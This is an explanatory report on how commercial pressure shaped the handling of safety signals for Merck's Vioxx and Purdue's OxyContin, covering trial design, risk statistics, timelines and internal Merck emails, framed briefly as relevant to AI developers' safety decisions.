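# Revenue pressure and suppressed safety signals: Vioxx, OxyContin and AI safety decisions

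## The two drugs, the two companies and how drug harms are detected

A safety signal is evidence that a product may cause a harm, but not yet strong enough to prove it. The company that sells a drug usually pays for the trials, holds most of the data and hears early about side effects. It is therefore often the first to see a signal, but it loses sales if it acts on one. Lawsuits against two American companies made their internal documents public, leaving an unusually full record of how companies act in that position. Merck, one of the largest drug companies in the world, sold the arthritis painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, when it withdrew the drug because of heart attacks and strokes. Purdue Pharma, a much smaller private company, launched the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1996 and later faced thousands of lawsuits over addiction and overdose. AI developers face a similar conflict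 when they judge the safety of models they need to sell.

### How a drug reaches the market

Congress strengthened American drug law after two disasters. In the 1930s, at least 107 people died from Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial medicine whose maker had checked its taste and colour but not its toxicity (Coca, Coca-Asensio and Esteban Bueno, *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, 2022). Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) demand evidence of safety. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused limb malformations in thousands of babies around the world, Congress also required companies to show that a drug works.

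A company normally tests a new drug first in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to learn what dose they tolerate. It then tests the drug in a few hundred patients, and finally in larger "Phase III" trials, which provide most of the evidence for approval. FDA staff review the data and decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the intended patients. If they approve the drug, the agency and the company agree on a label, the official prescribing information. The label lists the drug's uses, doses and known risks, and limits what the company may claim. The FDA can later require label changes, including a boxed warning, the strongest warning it can place on an approved drug.

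The FDA has less control over advertising. According to GAO's *Prescription Drugs* (2003), an investigation of OxyContin by the audit office of the US Congress, companies must send promotional material to the FDA when they first use it but generally do not have to wait for approval, so the FDA tends to object after doctors have seen the material. It sends an "untitled letter" for lesser violations and a "warning letter" for serious or repeated ones. The FDA received about 34,000 pieces of promotional material in 2001, and in 2002 it had 39 staff positions to oversee all prescription drug advertising in the country.

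### How to read a trial result

Suppose 4,000 patients enter a one-year trial. Half, picked at random, take a new drug, and the other half take a comparator, which is an older drug or a placebo. Twenty patients on the new drug and ten on the comparator have heart attacks.

The relative risk is the rate in one group divided by the rate in the other, here 1 percent divided by 0.5 percent, or 2. The absolute risk is the rate itself, which rises by half a percentage point, or one extra heart attack for every 200 patients who take the drug for a year. The same result can sound alarming when described as a doubling and trivial when described as half a point. In a million patients, it would mean 5,000 extra heart attacks a year.

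Some of the gap could be luck. A 95 percent confidence interval is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, and here it runs from about 0.9 to 4.3. On a logarithmic scale, the usual approximation for its limits is the logarithm of the relative risk plus or minus 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b − 1/n₁ − 1/n₂), where a and b are the numbers of heart attacks in the two groups and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients. Because the interval includes 1, which means no difference, researchers would by convention call the doubling "not statistically significant". But this result doesn't show that the drug is safe, because on this approximation the data fit a fourfold increase exactly as well as no increase. Safety questions need such large trials because, when events are rare, precision depends almost entirely on the number of heart attacks, not the number of patients. With 200 heart attacks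 against 100, in a trial ten times the size, the interval would narrow to between 1.6 and 2.5.

The choice of comparator can change a trial's result. Suppose 2,000 untreated patients would have ten heart attacks in a year, and a trial compares a new drug with an older one in groups of that size. If the new drug has no effect on the heart and the older drug prevents half of all heart attacks, there will be ten heart attacks in the new drug's group and five in the other, a relative risk of 2. If both drugs double the risk, there will be twenty in each group, and the new drug will look harmless. In either case, a placebo group would show the new drug's actual effect.

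Researchers must also decide which events to count. An intention-to-treat analysis counts every event among patients assigned to a treatment, whether or not they stayed on it. An on-treatment analysis counts only events that occur while patients take the drug or within a short fixed period afterwards, often 14 days. If six of the twenty heart attacks on the new drug, and one of the ten on the comparator, came months after the patients had stopped treatment, the intention-to-treat comparison is still 20 against 10. The on-treatment comparison is 14 against 9, and the relative risk falls from 2 to about 1.6 (assuming equal time on treatment). On-treatment counting makes sense for a harm that ends when the drug leaves the body, because later events only obscure the drug's effect. It misses a harm that outlasts the treatment, and it can mislead when patients stop because they already feel ill.

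### Why harms appear late

Showing that a painkiller works takes far fewer patients than showing that it is safe. Most patients in pain will notice relief within days or weeks, but only a few in every thousand will have a heart attack in a year. As El-Malah, Gineinah and colleagues note in *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* (2022), the class of drugs that includes Vioxx won approval on relatively small and short trials. If four in every thousand patients normally have a heart attack each year, a six-month trial with 1,000 patients in each group should see about two heart attacks in the comparator group, and about four in the drug group if the drug doubles the risk. The confidence interval for the relative risk would run from 0.4 to 11, so a regulator would learn almost nothing about whether the drug causes heart attacks. A harm that takes longer than six months to develop would not show up at all.

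Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and companies send in when they suspect a side effect. Coca and colleagues trace the growth of these voluntary systems to thalidomide, which caused the sort of harm they catch well. A letter to *The Lancet* describing 52 malformed children carried weight because such malformations were rare. Heart attacks are common, especially among the older people who take arthritis drugs. If a million patients would ordinarily have 10,000 heart attacks a year and a drug adds 5,000 more, no doctor can tell which ones the drug caused, and most will see no reason to file a report. The reports that do arrive can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows what share of cases they represent. Detecting the increase requires a controlled comparison, either in a large trial or in a study of medical records.

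Clinical trials also miss opioid abuse, because patients in trials swallow their tablets as instructed and people who crush tablets to snort or inject them do not enrol. GAO found the government's monitoring data too weak to show how OxyContin's availability was related to its abuse. One of the main databases collected data from hospitals and medical examiners in metropolitan areas, although the first reports of OxyContin abuse came largely from rural areas. It seldom identified a drug by brand, and its figures were about a year behind.

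### Vioxx and Merck

Vioxx is the brand name of rofecoxib, a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID) like aspirin, ibuprofen and naproxen. NSAIDs block cyclooxygenase (COX), an enzyme the body uses to make prostaglandins, chemical messengers that contribute to pain and swelling. Doctors had clear evidence by 1938 that long-term use of these drugs damages the stomach, but the likely reason emerged only decades later, when researchers found that COX has two forms. COX-1 is always active and helps maintain the stomach's protective lining, while COX-2 appears mainly in response to inflammation. The older drugs block both, so a drug that blocked only COX-2 ought to relieve pain without damaging the stomach.

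Vioxx's selling point was a lower risk of stomach and bowel complications. El-Malah and colleagues report that in a Merck trial of 8,076 patients, Vioxx relieved arthritis about as well as naproxen, with about half as many serious complications of this kind. But COX enzymes also influence clotting. COX-1 in blood platelets produces thromboxane, which makes platelets clump together, while COX-2 helps to produce prostacyclin, which keeps them apart and widens blood vessels. A drug that suppresses prostacyclin but not thromboxane could in principle make clots more likely.

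The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 for osteoarthritis, acute pain in adults and menstrual symptoms, and later for rheumatoid arthritis, according to FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib)* (2004). Merck shipped the first supplies four days after approval. It had reason to hurry because Celebrex, a rival COX-2 drug from Pharmacia and Pfizer, had gone on sale that February. Celebrex earned about $1.5 billion in its first year and Vioxx about $400 million. Merck closed much of the gap in 2000, when Vioxx reached 48 percent of new American prescriptions in its class. In 2002, Merck spent $171 million promoting Vioxx to doctors while Pharmacia spent $133 million on Celebrex, according to ABC News' *Fast Facts on Vioxx*.

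Merck also needed new revenue because its patents were expiring. The patent on Vasotec, its blood-pressure drug, was to expire in August 2000, and those on Mevacor, Pepcid, Prilosec and Prinivil over the next two years, according to Pink Sheet's *Merck ready for first patent hurdle?*. In February 2001 CNN Money (2001) reported that Merck expected combined sales of Vasotec, Pepcid and Mevacor to fall that year from $3.2 billion to between $1.8 and $2 billion, and sales of Vioxx to rise from $2.2 billion to between $3 and $3.5 billion. Merck was thus counting on Vioxx to replace most of the sales lost on the other three drugs. Vioxx sales did not grow as forecast. Merck's whole category of painkillers and anti-inflammatories, which included Vioxx, brought in $2.4 billion in 2001, on the accounting basis of its *Form 10-K* (2004). Late that year Merck told analysts to expect no growth in earnings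 per share in 2002, mainly because of the Prilosec patent. Its shares fell nearly 10 percent that afternoon, according to Fox News' *Merck sees no earnings growth in 2002*.

Vioxx accounted for about 11 percent of Merck's sales in 2003, or $2.5 billion of $22.5 billion. Culp and Berry (2007), in *Merck and the Vioxx Debacle*, overstate Merck's dependence on the drug when they call it the best-selling in the company's history. Merck's accounts show higher sales for Zocor, its cholesterol drug, at $5.2 billion in 2004. According to Merck's *2004 Annual Report*, the company's total sales grew by 2 percent that year, although it withdrew Vioxx. The pressure came from timing, because Vioxx was one of five products that Merck presented to investors as its platform for growth, and Zocor was due to lose American exclusivity in June 2006.

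Investors treated Vioxx as more than a tenth of the business. Merck's shares fell by $12.07, or 27 percent, on the day of the withdrawal, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. With about 2.2 billion shares outstanding, the fall erased about $27 billion of market value, more than ten years of Vioxx sales at the 2003 rate. Investors were presumably pricing in lawsuits as well as lost revenue.

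### OxyContin and Purdue

OxyContin contains oxycodone, an opioid that doctors had long prescribed in products such as Percocet. Purdue developed a tablet that releases the drug slowly, so patients take it every 12 hours. Because each tablet has to last longer, it can hold more oxycodone than an ordinary one. Crushing it releases the whole dose at once. The FDA approved OxyContin in 1995 for moderate-to-severe pain lasting more than a few days. The government placed it in Schedule II, the category for medicines with an accepted use and a high potential for abuse.

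Sales more than doubled in each of the next two years after the 1996 launch and kept rising after reports of abuse reached the press in 2000. These are the American figures that GAO compiled:

| Year | Sales ($ million) | Prescriptions (million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 45 | 0.3 |
| 1997 | 125 | 0.9 |
| 1998 | 286 | 1.9 |
| 1999 | 555 | 3.5 |
| 2000 | 982 | 5.9 |
| 2001 | 1,355 | 7.2 |
| 2002 | 1,537 | 7.2 |

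By 2001 OxyContin accounted for 90 percent of Purdue's prescription sales, whereas Merck could lose Vioxx and still grow. Members of the Sackler family owned Purdue, so OxyContin's gains and losses fell on one family. Unlike Merck, Purdue had no public shareholders, no share price to defend and no duty to publish annual accounts.

### Timeline: Vioxx

- **February 1999:** Celebrex goes on sale.
- **20 May 1999:** The FDA approves Vioxx.
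- **2000:** In VIGOR, a large Merck trial, more patients have heart attacks on Vioxx than on naproxen.
- **September 2001:** The FDA warns Merck for playing down the drug's cardiovascular risks, as ABC News reports.
- **April 2002:** Merck adds a cardiovascular precaution to the label on the FDA's instruction.
- **30 September 2004:** Merck (2004) announces a worldwide withdrawal after APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial in patients with a history of bowel polyps. By Merck's estimate, about 20 million Americans have taken the drug.
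- **18 February 2005:** FDA advisers vote 17 to 15 that the balance of benefit and risk supports marketing Vioxx.
- **November 2007:** Merck agrees to settle the litigation for $4.85 billion without admitting fault, according to El-Malah and colleagues.

### Timeline: OxyContin

- **1995:** The FDA approves OxyContin.
- **1996:** Purdue launches it.
- **Early 2000:** News reports of abuse and diversion, the movement of prescribed tablets into illegal sale or use, begin to appear in several states.
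- **July 2001:** The FDA adds a boxed warning and narrows the description of the drug's use.
- **January 2003:** The FDA sends Purdue a warning letter about two journal advertisements.
- **2007 and 2020:** Purdue companies plead guilty to federal charges, the two pleas noted in 1stOncology's *Purdue Pharma dissolves in bankruptcy, names board of nonprofit successor*.
- **2019:** Purdue files for bankruptcy.
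- **18 November 2025:** A court confirms its bankruptcy plan.
- **1 May 2026:** The plan takes effect, according to Purdue Pharma's *Notice of (I) Occurrence of Effective Date* (2026). Purdue ceases operations and a new entity, Knoa Pharma, succeeds it, as reported in NTD's *Purdue Pharma Dissolves in Bankruptcy, Names Board of Nonprofit Successor* (2026).

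## How Merck's trials were designed and what they could not show

Merck's scientists discussed a possible heart problem well before Vioxx went on sale, but the trials they ran for approval could neither confirm it nor rule it out. A trial can reveal a harm only if the researchers enrol people who are at risk of it, follow them for long enough, count the right events and compare them with a group whose risk they know. Merck made most of these choices with pain relief and stomach damage in mind.

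### The prostacyclin study

In 1997 Garret FitzGerald, a University of Pennsylvania researcher with funding from Merck, found that rofecoxib (Vioxx) reduced the body's production of prostacyclin, which opposes clotting. The finding came from a kidney study, according to Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), which the company wrote for the agency's advisers after the drug's withdrawal. COX-2 drugs cut the amount of a prostacyclin breakdown product in urine by 50 to 70 percent. Older NSAIDs cut it about as much, but they also suppress thromboxane, which promotes clotting and which Vioxx does not affect.

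FitzGerald took the results to Merck before publishing them. According to Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* (2008), he had to resist requests to tone down his conclusion and remove references to other researchers' work that supported it. When he suggested that Merck and a competitor investigate the risk, both refused.

The finding was an early and weak safety signal, a chemical change in urine that wasn't linked to any heart attacks. Merck had a reasonable scientific objection, because the urine test can't show which tissue was making less prostacyclin. Merck's later experiments in rabbits and dogs suggested that arteries make prostacyclin mainly through COX-1, which Vioxx doesn't block. But Merck did that work after 1998, so it can't have been the reason for the requests to FitzGerald.

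Merck disclosed the result to the FDA, submitting the data with its application in 1998. That year it also arranged for panels of outside specialists to review suspected clotting events in its future trials without knowing which drug each patient had taken. Merck took the theory seriously enough to collect cases, but it did not design a trial to test it.

### The argument over aspirin

Merck's staff were already worried about heart attacks in 1996 because they had to decide whether to allow aspirin in their trials. Many people with arthritis take low-dose aspirin to protect their hearts, but aspirin damages the stomach. If Merck let trial patients take it, aspirin would cause ulcers in both groups and make the advantage of Vioxx harder to see. A 1996 memo made this point, according to California Healthline's *Internal E-mails Indicate Merck Was Aware of Vioxx Risks*, a summary of *Wall Street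 Journal* reporting. If Merck barred aspirin, patients on an older painkiller might still get some aspirin-like protection from it, while patients on Vioxx would get none. The epidemiologist Bruce Psaty (2004) told the Senate Finance Committee that in November 1996 Merck scientists had predicted more heart disease on Vioxx than on an aspirin-like drug.

In February 1997 Briggs Morrison, a Merck researcher, argued for allowing aspirin in the study. "Real world is everyone is on it so why exclude", he wrote in a message from a later court case, quoted by the Sun Journal. He warned that without aspirin there would be more clots, and that would "kill drug". His colleague Alise Reicin replied that Merck was in a "no-win situation", according to *Recall Timeline*, a chronology by the law firm Saunders Lawyers. Allowing aspirin could raise the relative risk, evidently of stomach bleeding, but "the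 possibility of increased CV events is of great concern". She suggested excluding people at high cardiovascular risk so that a difference between the groups "would not be evident".

Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, defended the 1996 discussions in testimony printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005). He said that nobody then had even a theory that COX-2 drugs could harm the heart, and that his scientists expected the older painkillers to protect it. The timing supports his account, since FitzGerald's finding came later. But Krumholz, Hines and colleagues, who studied the company's documents at the request of plaintiffs, write in *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007) that some Merck scientists had worried about the balance of prostacyclin and thromboxane since the drug's early development.

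But the distinction matters less than Gilmartin implied for a patient choosing between the two painkillers. Compared with the other drug, Vioxx carries the same extra risk whether it causes heart attacks or the other drug prevents them. Merck also had a good medical reason to exclude high-risk patients from a trial without aspirin, because going without it could endanger them, but the reason Reicin gave in the quoted message was how the results would look.

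### How many patients a cardiac trial needs

If a drug doubles everyone's risk of a heart attack, excluding high-risk patients leaves the relative risk at 2 but reduces the number of heart attacks in the trial, which makes the estimate less precise.

Psaty used a baseline of 5 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients a year to illustrate the effect of Vioxx. Suppose that 5 in 1,000 patients would have a heart attack in a year without the drug, and that the drug doubles this to 10. Researchers usually want at least an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real, which they call 80 percent power. The number of patients they need in each group is roughly

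n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two risks, 1.96 comes from the 95 percent confidence level and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With p₁ = 0.005 and p₂ = 0.01, the first term is 7.84 and the rest comes to 595, so n is about 4,700. The trial needs 9,400 patients, each followed for a full year, and should see about 23 heart attacks in one group and 47 in the other. Even then, one such trial in five would miss the doubling.

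The same formula shows how much depends on who enrols and how large the harm is:

| Heart attacks per 1,000 a year without the drug | With the drug | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 2,300 |
| 5 | 10 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 4 | 11,700 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 15,600 |

Merck's approval trials were much smaller than this. Psaty reports that the FDA's reviewer counted 58 studies in which 3,629 patients took Vioxx, most of them for short periods. Only 371 had taken the 12.5 mg dose for more than a year, and 381 the 25 mg dose. In the arthritis trials with placebo groups, Merck had 516 patient-years of data on Vioxx and 156 on placebo (a patient-year is one patient followed for one year). At a rate of 5 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years, fewer than one would be expected in the placebo group.

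The trials produced so little data that the estimated cardiovascular risk depended on which events and studies were counted. Merck counted serious clotting events of all kinds in those trials and found 14 patients with events on Vioxx and 4 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.06 with a confidence interval from 0.34 to 3.23. The FDA's reviewer looked at the six-week studies and found cardiovascular events in 12 of 1,631 patients on Vioxx and 1 of 412 on placebo, a threefold difference. The usual approximation gives an interval from 0.4 to 23 around that figure. Both intervals were too wide to show whether Vioxx raised the risk. The reviewer wrote that "a larger database will be needed", but the FDA approved Vioxx without waiting for one.

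Merck had more data comparing Vioxx with other painkillers, mainly ibuprofen and diclofenac. The relative risk in those comparisons was 0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.50 to 1.67, so Vioxx was unlikely to be twice as dangerous as those drugs. That is reassuring only if those drugs are harmless to the heart. In 2004 the FDA's Sandra Kweder told the Senate committee that an observational study had found that diclofenac's risk was close to that of low-dose Vioxx, a possibility the agency had not previously considered.

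The patients were also healthier than the people who would later take the drug. In *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data*, Whitstock, Pearce and colleagues (2011) reviewed 14 reports of rofecoxib trials. They accept exclusions that the research question requires, such as keeping people with ulcers out of a stomach study, but the exclusion of people with heart and blood vessel disease stood out to them. Most of the older Australian arthritis patients in their sample had a major condition that the trials excluded.

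Merck's tables suggest that these exclusions were looser in practice, since 39 percent of the Vioxx patients in the placebo-controlled arthritis trials had high blood pressure. But only 8 percent had a history of symptomatic artery disease, while Psaty cites an observational study in which 42 percent of Vioxx users had a history of major cardiovascular disease.

### VIGOR

Merck began its largest stomach study, VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research), in January 1999, four months before Vioxx was approved. It enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took 50 mg of Vioxx a day and half took 500 mg of naproxen twice a day, for a median of nine months. The investigators counted bleeding, perforation and obstruction in the upper gut, along with ulcers that caused symptoms. According to Berman's *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*,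 Merck wanted the results to support a new label that dropped the stomach warning and added rheumatoid arthritis to the approved uses.

Merck designed most of the trial around the question of stomach safety. It chose the 50 mg dose, twice the highest it recommended for long-term use, in consultation with the FDA to make the test demanding. Aspirin blocks COX-1, so results from patients who took both drugs would have shown little about the benefit of sparing COX-1. Gilmartin told the senators that a placebo group would have been neither ethical nor practical because it would have left people in arthritic pain without treatment for so long. *The Vioxx Litigation*, law professor Tigar's study of two of the court cases, gives the same explanation.

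The high dose and the ban on aspirin both made cardiac harm easier to see, and Morrison had warned against the ban for that reason. A company set on hiding a heart risk would not have chosen both. Merck accepted the risk of exposing cardiac harm because its claim that Vioxx was easier on the stomach depended on the ban.

Merck excluded patients who needed aspirin for their hearts. Berman also lists angina, heart failure, past heart attacks, bypass surgery, stroke and uncontrolled high blood pressure as grounds for exclusion. About half of those who enrolled still had at least one cardiovascular risk factor, but only 4 percent had a history of symptomatic artery disease.

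VIGOR produced about 2,700 patient-years of data in each group. At a baseline rate of 5 heart attacks per 1,000 patients a year, a trial of that size has only about a 56 percent chance of detecting a doubling. VIGOR still detected a difference because the gap in heart attacks was about fivefold. But it had no placebo group, so it could not show on its own whether Vioxx had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them. El-Malah and colleagues call the result inconclusive for this reason.

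Psaty and Merck disagree about whether VIGOR was meant to study the heart, but their accounts are compatible. Psaty testified that cardiovascular events were not a safety outcome when the trial began. Merck replied in *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* that the protocol called for outside panels to judge them. Merck planned to collect the events in VIGOR but to analyse them only in combination with those from other trials, reasoning that a single trial would have too few. It analysed VIGOR's events separately because the trial's safety monitoring board asked it to. Pooling adds patients, but it can't reveal a slow harm if most of them took the drug for only a few weeks.

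### ADVANTAGE

In 1999, Merck ran a second large trial comparing Vioxx with naproxen, called ADVANTAGE. More than 5,500 patients with osteoarthritis received either 25 mg of Vioxx or the usual dose of naproxen for 12 weeks. The trial's official purpose was to compare how well patients' stomachs tolerated the two drugs. Merck was already studying this in VIGOR, a longer trial that measured more serious outcomes.

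Internal documents suggest the study had another purpose. Farsetta reported for PR Watch that one gives the aim as "to accelerate uptake and advocacy for Vioxx", and that another, which nominated the study for a marketing award, describes it as "designed and executed in the spirit of Merck marketing principles". The industry calls this a seeding trial, in which a company recruits practising doctors as investigators so that they get used to prescribing its drug. Patients accept the risks of an experiment without knowing that its main purpose is to promote sales.

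The researchers who published the documents had worked as paid consultants in lawsuits against Merck. Merck said their article contained many inaccuracies, that the scientific department of its US Human Health organisation had designed and run the trial, and that there were legitimate reasons to do it. Even by Merck's account, then, ADVANTAGE was designed and run outside the company's research laboratories. Prospect reports that the head of those laboratories, Edward Scolnick, had never wanted the trial to go ahead and feared that an "intellectually redundant" study would complicate his negotiations with the FDA over the label. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, Jeffrey Lisse, the first author of the published results, said that Merck designed, paid for and ran the trial and came to him only after it was over.

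ADVANTAGE provided very little evidence about heart risk. Its 5,500 patients were treated for twelve weeks, a total of about 1,270 patient-years. At the baseline used above, there would be about three heart attacks on naproxen and six on Vioxx if the risk on Vioxx were double. A full year of treatment would have produced about 14 and 28.

### The cardiovascular trial that Merck never ran

VIGOR and ADVANTAGE together enrolled more than 13,500 people, well above the 9,400 in the calculation, so Merck could find enough patients. The difficulty was choosing which groups to compare. People in chronic pain can't spend a year on placebo, and it is hard to justify giving a drug to people who don't need it just to see whether it harms them.

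Merck announced in December 2001 that it would run cardiovascular outcome studies of its COX-2 drugs. It considered comparing Vioxx with another NSAID in arthritis patients, which would have answered the question those patients faced, but after consulting experts it preferred a placebo comparison. It then considered studying patients with acute heart disease, whom Vioxx might in theory have helped. It rejected that plan because these patients were medically unstable, because all of them would need aspirin, which might mask any clotting caused by Vioxx, and because the results might not apply to people with arthritis.

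Merck eventually decided to combine the cardiovascular data from three placebo-controlled trials that each tested Vioxx for a new use. APPROVe enrolled about 2,600 people with a history of bowel polyps. VICTOR was to enrol 7,000 patients who had undergone colon cancer surgery, and ViP more than 15,000 men at risk of prostate cancer. The participants did not need painkillers and might benefit from Vioxx, so a placebo group was ethical. Merck also had two placebo-controlled trials in people with memory loss or early Alzheimer's disease. These participants were older than most trial patients, so they should have had more heart attacks per year of follow-up.

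The plan had scientific merit. If everyone in APPROVe had stayed for its full three years, the trial would have had roughly a 70 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the event rate from 5 per 1,000. According to Pink Sheet, the head of Merck's laboratories, Peter Kim, said that APPROVe was under way before the VIGOR results arrived and that Merck then added a cardiovascular safety endpoint. APPROVe did eventually settle whether Vioxx raised cardiovascular risk. Its three-year length was essential because, by Merck's analysis, the two groups diverged only after 18 months, so a one-year trial of any size could have missed the difference.

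The weakness of the combined analysis was its timing. Merck had the prostacyclin evidence by April 1998 but did not finalise the protocol until October 2002. Most of the 25,000 patients were to come from VICTOR, which was to start in 2002, and ViP, which started in 2003 and was planned to last six years. An outside board was to monitor the combined data during the trials, but it never met, because the APPROVe results led Merck to withdraw Vioxx first. Psaty concluded that Merck's failure to run large, long trials sooner had let millions of Americans take a drug whose cardiovascular safety was in question.

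Commercial incentives may help explain the delay. A trial in polyps or prostate cancer could open a new market for Vioxx, whereas a trial of heart attack risk could at best confirm what Merck was already telling doctors. Merck gave scientific and ethical reasons, which explain its choice of patients better than they explain the four years it took to settle on a plan.

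## The claim that naproxen explained the heart attacks

Merck received the first VIGOR results in March 2000. Patients on Vioxx had fewer stomach complications than patients on naproxen, as the company had hoped, but they had more heart attacks. The trial had no placebo group to show which drug was responsible for the difference in heart attacks, and Merck attributed it to naproxen.

### What VIGOR found

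In the full data, 20 of the 4,047 patients on Vioxx and 4 of the 4,029 on naproxen had heart attacks, according to Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information*. The rates were 0.5 percent and 0.1 percent, a relative risk of 5. There was about one extra heart attack for every 250 patients on Vioxx over a median of nine months. Outside specialists also confirmed strokes, unstable angina and other clotting events. With these included, 45 patients on Vioxx and 19 on naproxen had an event, a relative risk of 2.38 with a confidence interval from 1.39 to 4.00.

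The benefit to the stomach was of similar size. Merck's figures give these rates:

| Events per 1,000 patients treated for a year | Vioxx | Naproxen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks | 7.4 | 1.5 | +5.9 |
| All confirmed clotting events | 16.7 | 7.0 | +9.7 |
| Serious stomach events (perforation, obstruction, major bleeding) | 5.9 | 13.7 | −7.8 |
| All confirmed ulcers, bleeds and perforations | 20.8 | 44.9 | −24.1 |

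Across the whole trial, Vioxx patients had 16 more heart attacks than naproxen patients and about 21 fewer serious stomach events. Berman recounts that Gurkipal Singh, who testified to the Senate in 2004, called halving stomach bleeds in exchange for a 500 percent increase in heart attacks an unattractive trade. His percentages make the trade look worse than it was, because naproxen patients had many more serious stomach events than heart attacks.

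The risk also varied widely between patients. About 15 percent of patients in VIGOR had a history of artery disease or at least two risk factors for it. Among them, the yearly rate of clotting events was 54 per 1,000 patients on Vioxx and 19 per 1,000 on naproxen. Among everyone else, the rates were about 10 and 5. A doctor who knew these figures could have prescribed Vioxx only to patients with vulnerable stomachs and healthy hearts, whichever drug was responsible for the difference.

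### How much naproxen had to explain

Let V be the risk of a heart attack on Vioxx relative to taking neither drug, and N the same for naproxen. VIGOR measured only their ratio:

V / N = 5

If Vioxx had no effect on the heart, V is 1 and N must be 0.2, so naproxen would have had to prevent 80 percent of heart attacks.

Aspirin, which doctors prescribe to prevent heart attacks, prevents far fewer than naproxen would have had to for the claim to hold. Aspirin cut heart attacks by about 30 percent in four prevention trials that Berman cites. Direct evidence on naproxen came from observational studies, which compare people who happen to take a drug with people who don't. In November 2004, a team led from the University of Berne published a combined analysis of 11 such studies in *The Lancet* and found a relative risk of 0.86, a reduction of 14 percent.

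The estimated risk from Vioxx depends on the effect assumed for naproxen. The intervals below are based on the one CMAJ gives for VIGOR's fivefold difference, 1.7 to 20.1, and are calculated as if naproxen's effect were known exactly.

| Share of heart attacks naproxen prevents | Relative risk left for Vioxx | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 1.0 | 0.3 to 4.0 |
| 30 percent, like aspirin | 3.5 | 1.2 to 14 |
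| 14 percent, the observational estimate | 4.3 | 1.5 to 17 |
| None | 5.0 | 1.7 to 20 |

If naproxen prevented heart attacks as well as aspirin does, the naproxen group would have had 5.7 heart attacks without the drug, instead of 4. Naproxen would then explain fewer than 2 of the 16 extra heart attacks in the Vioxx group.

The intervals are very wide because the comparison rests on only 24 heart attacks. If two of them had occurred in the naproxen group instead of the Vioxx group, the ratio would have been 3, and naproxen would have needed to prevent 67 percent of heart attacks to explain it. Even at the bottom of the interval, a ratio of 1.7, it would have needed to prevent 41 percent, more than aspirin does. Chance and naproxen together could have accounted for the result, but only if chance had exaggerated the difference and naproxen was also strongly protective.

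Merck's explanation required less protection from naproxen on the broader count of clotting events, but naproxen would still have had to prevent 58 percent of them. Aspirin prevented about 15 percent of all cardiovascular events in the same four trials. If naproxen were equally protective, Vioxx would still have a relative risk of 2.0.

### The evidence on Merck's side

The naproxen explanation had a reasonable biological basis, although an 80 percent reduction in heart attacks from naproxen would have been extraordinary. *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* (Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol, 2001) reports that naproxen suppressed platelet clumping by 93 percent in laboratory tests, compared with 92 percent for low-dose aspirin, about 80 percent for ibuprofen and about 40 percent for diclofenac. The paper also cites a trial in which flurbiprofen, another older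 painkiller, cut heart attacks by 70 percent compared with placebo.

In March 2000 Merck also checked for heart attacks and strokes in its placebo-controlled trials of Vioxx in people with memory loss or early Alzheimer's disease. It found no increase on Vioxx and sent the data to the FDA in June. Its earlier arthritis trials had shown no excess over ibuprofen, diclofenac or nabumetone either. If Vioxx looked dangerous only when compared with naproxen, and not with placebo or three other painkillers, then naproxen was the obvious explanation for the difference.

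The heart attack rate on naproxen is hard to interpret without knowing what rate was normal for these patients. Mukherjee and colleagues compared VIGOR with the placebo groups of the four aspirin trials, where 0.52 percent of people had a heart attack each year. The rate on Vioxx was 0.74 percent, which they took as a sign that the drug promoted clots. The same comparison supports Merck's claim about naproxen at least as much. At 0.52 percent a year, each VIGOR group would have had about 14 heart attacks, but the Vioxx group had 6 more and the naproxen group had 10 fewer.

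The aspirin trials are a poor benchmark for VIGOR, as Mukherjee and colleagues partly concede. Rheumatoid arthritis raises the risk of a heart attack, and four-fifths of the VIGOR patients were women, while the aspirin trials enrolled mainly men. The Berne team's figures suggest a much lower normal rate. Across the Vioxx trials they collected, the median rate in the comparison groups was 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patients a year, almost exactly the rate on naproxen in VIGOR. By that standard, only the Vioxx patients in VIGOR had an unusually high rate. But many of those comparison groups were tiny, and most of the trials enrolled people with osteoarthritis, so neither benchmark can settle whether naproxen explained the difference in heart attacks.

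Merck and the FDA also disagreed about timing. Naproxen acts on platelets quickly, so if it were protecting patients, the gap between the two groups should have opened early and the ratio of their rates should have stayed roughly constant. Merck ran four kinds of statistical test and found no significant change in the ratio over time, though it admitted that the tests had limited power. FDA statisticians thought the rate on Vioxx had risen between the eighth and twelfth months, which would suggest that the harm built up with use. By the tenth month only about 1,070 patients remained in each group, too few to settle the disagreement.

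Berman argues that naproxen can't have protected the heart because events in its group also accumulated during the year. That doesn't follow, because events would still accumulate if naproxen prevented only some heart attacks.

### What Merck's scientists told each other

Edward Scolnick, the head of Merck's laboratories, first blamed Vioxx for the cardiovascular events. In an email to colleagues on 9 March 2000, quoted by Berman, he wrote that the events "are clearly there" and were "mechanism based as we worried it was". He meant that blocking COX-2 caused both the drug's benefit and the harm. He also planned to seek more data before presenting the results to the public, according to California Healthline. Merck announced the results in a press release that month.

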